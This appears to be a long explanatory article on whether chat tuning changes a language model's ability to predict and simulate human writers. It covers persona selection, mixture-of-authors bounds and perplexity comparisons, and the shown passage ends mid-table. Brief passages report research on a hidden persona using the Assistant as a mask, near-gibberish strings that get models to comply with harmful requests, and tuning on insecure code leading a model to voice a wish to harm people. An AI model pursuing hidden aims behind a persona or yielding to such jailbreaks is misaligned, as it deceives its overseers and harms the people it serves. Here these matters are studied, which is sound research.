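# Whether chat-tuned language models can still simulate other writers and characters

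## How a predictor of human text becomes a chat assistant

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict a huge collection of text, most of it written by people for other people, such as web pages, books, forum threads, scientific papers and computer code. A network that has only been pretrained is called a base model. During post-training, the developers train the same network further until it answers questions and follows instructions the way a helpful assistant would, and the result is called a chat-tuned model.

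A base model can continue a text in the manner of almost any kind of writer who appears often enough in its training text. A chat-tuned model writes by default as one character, which researchers call the Assistant, and it is unclear what happens to its ability to write as others. The answer has some practical importance because social scientists already use these models to estimate survey answers and simulate social media users, as Barolo (2026) describes in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers.

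### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are tokens, meaning words or fragments of words, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. In pretraining, the network predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it. In the sentence "The answer is a question", an example from the essay *Simulators* (2022), it has to predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on. Each time, the training procedure compares the network's probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable in future. The Allen Institute for AI did this over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens for its open model Olmo 3, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3*. To write new text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer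 text. From here on, "predictor" means the whole mapping from any preceding text to probabilities for the next token.

Knowing who is writing makes the next word easier to guess, so authors matter to this procedure even though they aren't an explicit part of it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so general facts about rutabagas are little help. A good continuation depends on what else a person with that belief would be likely to believe.

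Andreas also built a toy version of the problem, an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, who is not named. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear classifier could then identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. Setting the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author made it produce that author's propositions in 89% of samples. The network could write like an author with a consistent view of the toy world, even though the network as a whole had no such view.

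Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value predicted a positive or negative rating with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at an extreme value made the generated reviews positive or negative. Andreas acknowledges that models generally infer a text's author less cleanly than in these cases. In one sample in the paper, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before a mother's death but then remembers her always making it.

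Such an inferred writer is usually called a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, and their persona is what lets a reader predict both.

A base model given a forum thread produces the next post, perhaps from a new user with a different temper and worse spelling. Given a chapter of a novel, it continues the scene. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shows the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continuing a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing this requires some model of what each character wants and knows. A base model will write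 both sides of a dialogue. It may answer a bare question, or it may add four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Accuracy about the world matters only so far as the likely writer is accurate, so if that writer would get the physics wrong, the best prediction will also get it wrong.

### Log loss, perplexity, entropy and calibration

Four quantities describe how good a predictor is and how it spreads its bets.

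Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, one given 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. The average loss over those three tokens is 2.23 nats.

Perplexity is the exponential of that average. In the example it is about 9.3, as if the model had been choosing among about nine equally likely tokens each time. Because perplexity grows exponentially with loss, a small rise of 0.1 nats per token increases it by about 10.5%, here from 9.3 to 10.3.

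Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, regardless of which token comes next. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for three candidate tokens give an entropy of 1.04 nats, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39 nats.

A model can become more decisive while getting worse at predicting people. Suppose that people in this position write the three tokens 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. The first model's average log loss is then 1.04 nats, which equals its entropy and is the lowest any predictor could achieve. The second, more confident model has an average log loss of 1.55 nats, which makes its perplexity two thirds higher. An evaluation based only on the most likely token would miss this difference, because both models rank the same token first.

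Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and how often things happen. Of all the events to which it gives 70%, about 70% should occur; if only half do, the model is overconfident. Pretraining pushes toward calibration because log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 nats and a forecast of 90% has an average loss of 0.76. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skillful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, one who says "30% chance of rain" every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

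### The stages of post-training

Developers can get a rough assistant out of a base model without further training. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt that contains fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully, followed by a new request. The most likely continuation is another helpful reply. This method leaves the network unchanged, whereas post-training modifies it.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts together with good answers and train the network to predict those answers, using the same loss as in pretraining. The early template for this was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They had about 13,000 training prompts and about 40 contractors. The prediction loss on held-out examples stopped improving after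 one pass through the data, but they trained for sixteen because longer training improved human ratings of the answers.

Preference training uses comparisons instead of example answers. The contractors for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred. Direct preference optimization, a now common method that needs less compute, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Its formula matters mainly for its effect on the variety of a model's output. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper, gives a compact account of these methods.

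In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For InstructGPT, the score came from the reward model. Newer recipes add tasks whose results a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, gives as examples a math answer that matches the known one and code that passes its tests.

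In pretraining, log loss rewards a model for giving each possible continuation its true probability, whereas a reward for good answers favors putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if only one person in a hundred would have written it. Ouyang and colleagues limited this with a per-token penalty for diverging from the model that supervised fine-tuning had produced. This only partly worked. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, but scores fell on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining text back into the process reversed much of the decline. None of those tests measured imitation of other writers, but the lower scores suggest that tuning on assistant answers can disturb abilities that have little to do with how the Assistant behaves. The penalty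 is also not universal today. Ettinger and colleagues left it out when they trained Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning.

Base models have changed too. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The fairest comparison available is between a base model and the chat-tuned model made from it, but recent base models may already tend to write as the Assistant.

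### One character out of many

The best-known version of this view is *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Janus was writing about base models such as GPT-3 and objected to treating them as agents with goals or as oracles that try to tell the truth. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text, which it calls "simulacra", to things that move according to those laws. A wrong answer may therefore be the simulated character's mistake and reveal little about what the simulator could produce from another prompt.

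In the comments beneath the essay, Oliver Habryka calls its core thesis wrong, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, someone can write a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, by starting with the primes and multiplying them. A predictor is given the product first and would have to factor it, so copying the author's thinking would not be enough. Rohin Shah accepts that the essay is poor evidence about what goes on inside the network, but defends it as a rough way to predict the output by working out what process most probably produced the text so far and what that process would write next. Shah's weaker claim is enough for the question of imitation, which depends on whether the model's probabilities fit the writer, not on whether anything in the network resembles a writer.

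Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to chat-tuned models in February 2026. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and fictional AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the product behaves. They describe this second step as an update on evidence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a base model starts with even odds on whether the Assistant is patient or curt, and that a patient character would give a particular training answer with probability 0.8 and a curt one with probability 0.1. The probability that the Assistant is patient rises to 0.89 after that example and to 0.98 after a second like it. In this idealized picture, the update changes the odds on who the Assistant is but leaves the network's model of how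 curt people write unchanged.

There is evidence that the Assistant draws on what the model learned before chat training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) identified directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and found that directions taken from early in pretraining still shift those traits in the chat-tuned model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that training a model on third-person stories about human characters passed some of their traits on to the Assistant. Both results fit the selection picture, but neither paper tests how well the chat-tuned model still predicts anyone else. The second result may even be a reason for worry, because if stories about people can alter the Assistant through machinery that the two share, then extensive training on the Assistant could also alter how the model simulates people.

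Marks and colleagues say the important unsettled question is whether the Assistant's character explains everything a chat-tuned model does. At one end of the range they consider, the network has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask; at the other, it is neutral and simulates whatever character the text calls for. They allow that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling software tools. They think the strictest reading, that tuning only reweights characters that were already there, is somewhat too strong for the evidence, and they expect chat-tuned models to become less like their base models as post-training gets bigger.

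Researchers can test the strict reading, which holds that tuning only chooses a character. If it is correct, a chat-tuned model given the right text to continue should predict the next words of a forum poster, a novelist or the user in a chat as well as its base model did.

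## What separates a new default character from a changed predictor

Testing the claim that tuning "only chooses a character" requires defining it more exactly. Tuning could preserve the model's ability to simulate every writer and still make its predictions worse for some of them, because the model now assigns the Assistant a high probability everywhere. The way extra log loss builds up over a long document can help distinguish this shift from damage to that ability, although several complications weaken the test.

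### A model as a weighted mix of authors

Suppose that a model's predictions are an average over many possible authors. Write c for the text so far, x for a continuation and z for an author. Then

p(x | c) = Σ w(z | c) p(x | c, z)

where the sum runs over all authors. The weight w(z | c) is the probability that z is the one writing, given the text so far. The other factor, p(x | c, z), is the probability that this author would continue with x, and it goes by the name of a conditional. For example, suppose a post about a broken boiler comes from a landlord with probability 0.7 and from a plumber with probability 0.3. If they would write "tenant" next with probabilities 0.10 and 0.01, the model should give "tenant" a probability of 0.073.

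*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to conversations. Its z covers a speaker's passing state, such as emotions and goals, as well as lasting character. *R2A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split between persona selection and persona realization. Zhang, You and colleagues note that the split describes behavior and doesn't require the network to contain two separate modules. They also define a gap for each part but measure both gaps by success at a task, so a model could close them without resembling any human writer.

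Tuning can change the mix in three ways. The mildest is to raise the Assistant's weight only where an assistant would be speaking, such as after the marker that opens its turn in a chat. Forum threads and novels keep their old probabilities. Only this first change is pure selection. Second, tuning could raise the Assistant's weight everywhere, so that the model starts on a forum thread as if the Assistant had probably written it. Each author would still write as before, but the model would need more text to settle on the right one. Third, tuning could change the conditionals, so that the model's version of the landlord becomes more polite or stops making typos. More evidence that the landlord is writing wouldn't bring the original back.

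These changes can look the same to users. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to produce this denial by simulating a version of Alice who lies, which is a changed conditional, or by switching to Bob for that one topic, which is a changed weight.

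### Why training is unlikely to change only the weights

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for diverging from the model's starting point, as it did for InstructGPT. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out where such training ends up if it succeeds completely:

p′(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here p is the original model, p′ is the tuned one, r(x) is the reward for the text x, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

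Putting the mixture into the formula shows that training with this penalty changes how each author writes, as well as the odds on who is writing. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a patient author replies politely 90% of the time and a curt author 20% of the time, and that the two start with even odds. Suppose also that polite replies earn 2β more reward than rude ones, which multiplies their relative probability by about 7.4. The patient author's weight then rises from 50% to 75%, and the curt author's own replies go from 20% polite to 65% polite. The conditionals would stay the same only if everything a given author might write earned the same reward, but in practice people and reward models score individual answers.

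The formula also applies only to the kinds of text that training rewards. It doesn't show how the same change to the network affects the model's predictions of a novel or a forum thread. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses the hopeful view, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", on which tuning with human feedback amounts to conditioning the original model on some evidence. The paper accepts that the result of Korbak and colleagues would support this view if it held in practice, but doubts that the penalty does much. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty brought no more true reward than stopping the training early at the same distance from the original model. Those experiments don't settle the question, because they measured reward and the hypothesis is about how the model behaves on other kinds of text.

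Without any penalty, pure selection looks less likely, because reward alone favors always giving the single best answer, and no ordinary writer is that predictable.

### The most that new weights can cost

If tuning changes the weights and leaves every conditional alone, there is a limit to how much worse the model can get at predicting a document. Write w(z) and w′(z) for an author's weight before the first word, in the base model and the chat-tuned model. The two models give a whole document x the probabilities

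p(x) = Σ w(z) p(x | z) and p′(x) = Σ w′(z) p(x | z).

Let K be the largest value of w(z)/w′(z) for any author. Every term in the tuned model's sum is then at least 1/K times the matching term in the base model's sum, so p′(x) is at least p(x)/K. Taking logarithms gives

log p(x) − log p′(x) ≤ log K.

The left side is the chat-tuned model's extra log loss over the whole document. The right side doesn't depend on the document's length, so the average extra loss per token must shrink toward zero as the document gets longer.

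The same reasoning is standard in data compression, where the "authors" can be any set of rival forecasters. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, show that a Bayesian mixture loses at most −ln w to its best forecaster, where w is that forecaster's starting weight. This holds for every possible sequence of data, whatever their source. Each new token multiplies a forecaster's weight by the probability the forecaster gave that token, so a good forecaster with a low starting weight catches up.

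Suppose tuning cuts the true author's weight by a factor of 100,000 and no other author's by more. The extra loss is then at most ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats, for the whole document. Over 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0115 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 1.2%. Now suppose tuning leaves the weights alone but makes the predictions for each author worse by 0.1 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, this adds 100 nats of loss and raises perplexity by 10.5%. At 10,000 tokens, the change in weights raises perplexity by at most about 0.1%, while the worse predictions still raise it by 10.5%.

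Short texts are not enough to tell the two apart. Over 100 tokens, the reweighted model could be up to 12% worse, slightly more than the damaged one, and the two figures are equal at about 115 tokens. A typical chat message or survey answer is shorter than that.

A long document also allows a sharper test, because the loss from putting new weights on characters falls mostly near the beginning. If each token favors the true author over the Assistant by 0.5 nats on average, an author who starts at odds of 1 to 100,000 reaches even odds after 23 tokens. By then the model has incurred about 10.8 of the 11.5 nats of extra loss. If the gap between the base model and the chat-tuned model is as wide at the 900th token as at the beginning, it needs another explanation.

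*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples in a prompt as evidence about a persona, and direct changes to a network's internal activity as changes in how likely the model considers that persona before it sees the examples. On this account, a model switches to the persona quite suddenly once it has enough examples, and changing the starting probability makes the switch come earlier or later. By the same logic, if chat tuning changed only these starting probabilities, the tuned model should need more text than its base model to match a writer but should eventually match them just as well. If tuning damaged the model's ability to predict what a given writer would write, the match should level off at a lower quality.

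### Complications

The limit assumes that the weights stay on the true author once the text has moved them there. A chat-tuned model might instead drift back toward the Assistant at every token. Koolen and de Rooij analyze a similar scheme called Fixed Share, in which a forecaster has a fixed chance at each step of forgetting the past and returning to its starting weights. If that chance is 10% and the starting weights strongly favor the Assistant, the extra loss can be as high as 0.105 nats per token for as long as the text continues. This is nearly the same as the damage in the example above, even though every conditional is intact. Total extra loss that keeps growing therefore rules out a one-off change of weights, but it doesn't prove that the conditionals changed. The predictor has changed in either case, because the model's probabilities are off even deep inside someone else's document.

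Kang and colleagues think something similar happens in real models. They propose that tuning makes the personality part of z largely independent of the text so far, so the model can no longer "bind" to the person it is reading. This is part of their theory, and they don't measure the weights separately.

The distinction between changed weights and changed conditionals also depends on how finely one divides up the authors. If the chat-tuned model's landlord is more polite than before, one could call this a changed conditional, or one could say that the base model always contained a rude landlord and a polite landlord, and that tuning moved weight to the polite one. If every possible document has its own author, any change is a change of weights. The limit still holds, but it is useless, because K can be as large as any loss one might observe. So the claim that tuning only changes weights has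 content only if somebody fixes the list of authors, such as particular novelists or the members of one forum, before looking at the results.

The choice of authors matters too. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) studied how 57 personal attributes shift models' answers at different stages of training. Training sometimes strengthened the influence of personas in general but weakened that of one attribute. Separate adjustments for each attribute and task predicted the effects on 45 new questions modestly better than a single adjustment did, especially in OLMo-3. A chat-tuned model might therefore keep its ability to imitate some people and lose it for others, which an average over many writers could hide.

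A very small weight can also be hard to tell from none. Cutting an author's weight by a factor of about 10⁴³ lowers its log weight by 100 nats, as much as the damaged model in the example loses across 1,000 tokens. If the author's prose supplies 0.5 nats of evidence per token, about 200 tokens of it would offset the cut, and the model would simulate the author again. A user who supplies only a few sentences would never see this happen, so for that user the author is gone in practice. Experiments on recovery can test whether the network could still produce the author.

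Finally, real networks aren't exact mixtures. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to separate weights from conditionals. The researchers trained small networks on synthetic documents from five random sources, standing in for authors. They then tuned the networks toward one source and measured how quickly examples in the prompt improved predictions for each of the five. They fitted these learning curves with an equation that has separate terms for the probability the network assigns to a source and how well it models that source.

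Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning changed mostly the first term, and larger networks needed more tuning before it changed. Enough tuning also worsened the networks' knowledge of the other four sources. Direct preference optimization did more damage. It lowered the fitted probabilities for all five sources, including the one it was meant to favor, and the equation fitted less well as training went on. So both kinds of change occur in a setting where researchers know exactly who the authors are, and the balance between them depends on the method and amount of training.

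Arora and colleagues also compared the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They concluded that tuning had made unsafe behaviors less likely at the start but hadn't removed the model's knowledge of them. This is some evidence for reweighting in a real model. But the tests used multiple-choice questions and harmful requests, which are very different from predicting how a novelist finishes a paragraph. Equations with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the curves of real chat-tuned models about as well as the Bayesian ones did. Arora and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may have survived because developers use much less computing power for tuning than for pretraining, and that explanation gets weaker as post-training grows.

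Preference training may be the stage that matters most in larger models too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that the trait directions from pretraining lose strength mainly during direct preference optimization, and that later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks weakens them only slightly more. A weaker trait direction could reflect new weights or new conditionals, so this finding helps show when the change happens in training but not which kind of change it is.

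### From worse imitation to a changed predictor

The argument that tuning changes the predictor has two premises:

1. If tuning only selected a default character, a chat-tuned model would simulate everyone else as well as its base model does.
2. Chat-tuned models simulate other people worse than their base models do.

If both are true, tuning did more than select a character.

Under pure selection, tuning changes nothing outside assistant contexts, so the first premise holds by definition. If tuning raised the Assistant's weight everywhere, the premise holds only for texts long enough for the evidence of their true author to offset that increase.

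It is less clear whether anyone defends pure selection. The updating that Marks and colleagues describe is about what the Assistant is like, and they explicitly do not claim that the model always stays in character. So if chat-tuned models were worse at simulating other people, that would count more against the strict reading of their theory than against the theory as they state it.

The second premise is empirical, and it depends on what "simulate" means. Many researchers test a chat-tuned model by asking it to play someone, such as a landlord. The text so far then contains a request and ends where the Assistant's turn begins, so nearly all of the mixture's weight is on the Assistant, and the model produces the Assistant's impression of a landlord. A poor impression may only show that the Assistant is a poor actor, just as people can know a friend well enough to guess what he'll say next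 and still be terrible at imitating him.

The essay *LLMs roleplay characters* takes this idea furthest. It describes the persona selection model as the view that post-training teaches a model that a single persona, the Assistant, produces all of its text, which would make every role the model plays a performance by the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't go that far, and they give examples of models that stop playing the Assistant altogether. In one, a user's entire message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and Claude Opus 4.5 responded with many lines of Python code, apparently because such a placeholder often appears in programs that call a chat model.

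They do take seriously the reverse case, in which some hidden persona plays the Assistant. They distinguish faithful actors, who set their own goals aside while in character, from unfaithful ones, who let those goals distort the part. The distinction is just as useful when the Assistant plays a character. An Assistant that plays a villain but keeps him considerate and well spoken is an unfaithful actor, and its performance reveals little about how well the network could predict a real villain's next sentence.

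This problem can also affect comparisons of matched pairs. Kang and colleagues compared seven pairs on how well they could produce a human speaker's next turn. They gave the base models the plain dialogue and the chat-tuned models the same dialogue plus an instruction to simulate the user. This fairly compares how people actually use the two kinds of model, but a difference in the results could come from the training or from the instruction.

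A better test of the predictor leaves the Assistant out. A researcher can give both models in a pair the same human-written document, with no instruction or chat markers, and record the probability each model assigns to every actual next token. The models only score existing text, so neither has to play a character. Each prediction is also based on the person's actual words instead of the model's earlier guesses, so one bad guess can't make later predictions worse.

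Chat-tuned models seem to treat such text differently from a chat. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it produced the closing lines of a data file in which the request might have been an entry. They report that chat-tuned models' continuations outside chats generally look much like those of base models. However, this impression comes from reading samples, and a reader wouldn't notice a rise of 0.1 nats per token.

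### Evidence that is awkward for the persona selection model

Marks and colleagues discuss several behaviors that don't look like those of any plausible character. Chat-tuned models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed it in its private reasoning, denied it in its answer, and then apologized and confirmed it again. Certain strings of near-gibberish can make models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

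Their explanation is that the network is still simulating the Assistant, but badly. They compare this to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the real boiling point. It would be a mistake to read the line as an attempt to portray the character only if it served some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message.

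Explaining errors as failed attempts at a character is reasonable for arithmetic slips, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any odd behavior could be explained that way. It would also excuse any bad imitation of other people. Comparing a base model with the chat-tuned model made from it helps. If the base model predicts a forum poster well and the chat-tuned model doesn't, the failure can't be a limit that the network had all along.

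A reader commenting on the post by Marks and colleagues objects that, for much of their evidence, the opposite result would have supported their theory equally well. The main example is the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that such code is evidence of a malicious author. The reader replies that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so a model that stayed friendly would have fitted the theory too. One of the post's authors answers that the code in that experiment looked deliberately bad, and cites another case where training a model on archaic bird names led it to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. The reader admits that this case is harder to explain away.

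It would be easy to make the same mistake with imitation, by treating good imitation as a sign of an intact simulator and bad imitation as a sign of a poor actor. Measuring log loss on human documents makes this mistake less likely, because pure selection predicts in advance that there will be no extra loss.

The author who answers in the comments doesn't think there is great evidence either way on whether the Assistant explains everything that current models do. Marks and colleagues do report some observations that bear on the predictor. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to flip a coin. Heads means the Assistant gets a probability puzzle, and tails means it has to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the more agreeable outcome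 held up across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails, whereas the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

Selection alone doesn't easily explain this, because the user is writing and the outcome of a coin flip doesn't depend on the Assistant's preferences. If the coin is fair, odds of 88 to 1 give an average loss of 2.25 nats, compared with 0.69 for even odds. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or that the model has learned to expect stories that go the way the Assistant would like. In the mixture, the first would be a change in the conditionals, and the second would be closer to a change in the weights. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a single word in a chat is weak evidence about novels and forum threads.

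They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, without chat formatting, and it changed the subject every time. They compare this kind of behavior to a content filter on an otherwise neutral simulator. A filter would change the model's predictions for every author who writes about the forbidden subject but could leave its predictions for the rest of their writing unchanged. Averaging log loss over a mixed collection of documents would make a large change on a few subjects look like a small change everywhere, so researchers also need to report results by subject.

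Researchers can break a network's activity down into "features", patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. Most features work the same way before and after post-training. In a study by Minder and colleagues that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% were specific to the chat-tuned model. These features often concern refusals, false information or chat markers. Their small number suggests that most of the machinery survives post-training, but a count can't measure how much they change the probabilities for other people's text.

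The table lists what each kind of test can rule out when it compares a base model with its chat-tuned version.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on short human texts, without chat formatting | Pure selection, if the chat-tuned model does worse | Whether the weights or the conditionals changed |
| Log loss late in long human documents | A one-off change of weights, if the gap stays as wide | Changed conditionals or a constant drift back to the Assistant |
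| Playing a character on request | Severe loss of that character, if the imitation is good | Whether a bad imitation is only bad acting |
| Predicting a survey answer or other short choice | Unchanged probabilities in that setting, if the fit to people gets worse | Almost everything about the cause, because the text is so short |
| Adding examples of a writer to the prompt | Lasting damage to that writer's conditional, if the gap closes | Whether a remaining gap would close with more examples |

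## How well tuned models predict documents that people wrote

In published comparisons of chat-tuned models with their base models, the chat-tuned model almost always predicts human writing worse. The increase in perplexity ranges from almost nothing to more than 50%, depending on the model. Overconfidence, which is easy to correct, may explain some of this increase but can't explain all of it.

### Nine collections of text

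Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 2 with two chat-tuned versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and the base version of the first OLMo with one tuned on human preferences. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results apply to an older and lighter kind of post-training.

The test used nine collections of text in four groups. The first group was ordinary pretraining material: Wikipedia, scientific papers and C4, a large crawl of web pages. The second was BBC news stories and scientific papers that appeared after the models were developed. The third was a set of instructions with answers, and the fourth was three sets of conversations between people and assistants. Perplexity was higher after tuning in all four groups, and further training on the same kinds of text didn't close the gap.

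Higher perplexity on web pages is not very surprising, because nobody tuned these models to predict web pages. The result on conversations is more interesting, because if tuning had only given more weight to the Assistant, the tuned models should have become better at predicting what an assistant says. But the conversations also contain users' messages, and volunteers wrote many of the replies in one collection, which weakens this argument. A model that has learned to give one highly rated answer may be bad at predicting the many different answers that volunteers would write.

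### Overconfidence and misprediction

A model can have a high loss because it gives too much probability to the token people write most often, or because it ranks a different token as most likely. In the earlier example, people write three tokens 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. An overconfident model that gives them probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% has a loss of 1.55 nats, compared with 1.04 for a model that matches the actual frequencies.

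This overconfidence is easy to correct by dividing all the network's raw scores by a number, called the temperature, before the network turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even but keeps their order. At a temperature of about 4.2, the overconfident model gives 50%, 25% and 25%, and the extra loss disappears.

Another model might give the same three tokens 25%, 50% and 25%. Its loss is only 1.21 nats, but changing the temperature can't fix it, because that can't move the wrong token below the right one. Rescaling can at best make all three equally likely, for a loss of 1.10 nats. This model's problem is harder to repair even though its loss is lower, so perplexity alone doesn't show which problem a model has.

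To separate the two, Li and colleagues used a test that ignores the size of the probabilities. It is a version of the Shannon game, in which a player guesses the next word until getting it right. For each passage in LAMBADA, a collection of short narrative passages whose last word the model has to predict, they counted how many wrong guesses the model ranked above the right one.

| Llama 2 model | Average wrong guesses | Exact matches |
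|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 7.62 | 68.41% |
| 7B chat-tuned | 9.99 | 56.70% |
| 70B base | 6.18 | 67.60% |
| 70B chat-tuned | 8.64 | 66.47% |

The sizes are in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Both chat-tuned models needed more guesses. Overconfidence doesn't explain this, because rescaling can't change the order of the guesses.

At 70B, however, the exact-match rate fell by only about one percentage point, which may be noise, given that the 7B base model scored slightly higher than the 70B one. The large chat-tuned model therefore got the word right about as often as its base model, but when it was wrong, it was further off. If an exact match means no wrong guesses, the average number of wrong guesses on the remaining passages rose from about 19 to about 26.

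A few very bad predictions can also distort this kind of average. If the right word ranked 10,000th among the model's guesses in just one of 5,000 passages, that passage would add two wrong guesses to the average. The drop in exact matches at 7B is better evidence of misprediction, because a few outliers can't cause it.

Even a clear drop in the ranking of the novelist's word doesn't show that the model has become worse at simulating novelists. LAMBADA passages are only a few sentences long, so the drop could also come from the model giving too much weight to the Assistant at the start.

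### Confidence on the model's own text

Li and colleagues also compared each model's confidence on human text and on its own output. Chat-tuned models continuing their own text assigned their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. Base models averaged well below 0.7 on both human text and their own.

Li and colleagues counted the tokens that each model gave a probability above one in a hundred million. On human text, the count was slightly higher for the chat-tuned models than for their base models, so by this measure they were slightly less certain. On the models' own text, the chat-tuned models' count was much lower. The measure is crude because it mostly reflects very unlikely tokens. A model could still give many of these a probability above the threshold while becoming too confident in its most likely token.

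Still, the tuned model seems to have learned one narrow way of writing and to become very confident when the text so far fits it. Tuning is unlikely to have sharpened every prediction by the same amount, since that would have made the models more certain on human text as well. In terms of the mixture, the Assistant's conditional has become narrow, and human text moves at least some of the weight elsewhere. This supports the idea that the model can still tell other writers from the Assistant, but its perplexity on their text was higher.

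Chat-tuned models produce less varied text, which is easier for any model to predict. To test whether this explained the chat-tuned model's greater confidence, Li and colleagues adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model produced about equally varied text. The chat-tuned model was still more confident. The 70B base model was less confident even on text it had produced by always choosing its most likely token.

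They also trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activity of the 7B models to predict tokens up to three steps further ahead. The base model's activity was more useful for predicting the chat-tuned model's text than the other way round. One would expect this if the Assistant's way of writing were one of many that the base model can predict, and if tuning had made some of the others harder for the chat-tuned model to predict. But the classifiers only find information that is available in a simple form, so the chat-tuned model might contain more than they could extract.

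### Newer models on professional fiction

The best recent evidence comes from *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026), though its purpose was to test whether models write less surprising stories than people. Sui used 11 matched pairs of models and two sets of stories, one from *The New Yorker* and one from workshops for skilled writers. Each model received a story without chat markers or instructions. At every sentence, Sui recorded the model's log loss on the author's sentence and on a sentence of the same length that the model wrote instead.

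Sui reports each model's loss on its own sentences and the gap between that loss and its loss on the author's sentences. Adding the two gives only a rough estimate of how well each model predicts human fiction, because the published values are medians, and medians don't add exactly. The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories in nats per token, with the base model before the arrow and the chat-tuned model after it.

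| Model | Loss on its own sentences | Estimated loss on the author's sentences | Rise in perplexity on the author's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
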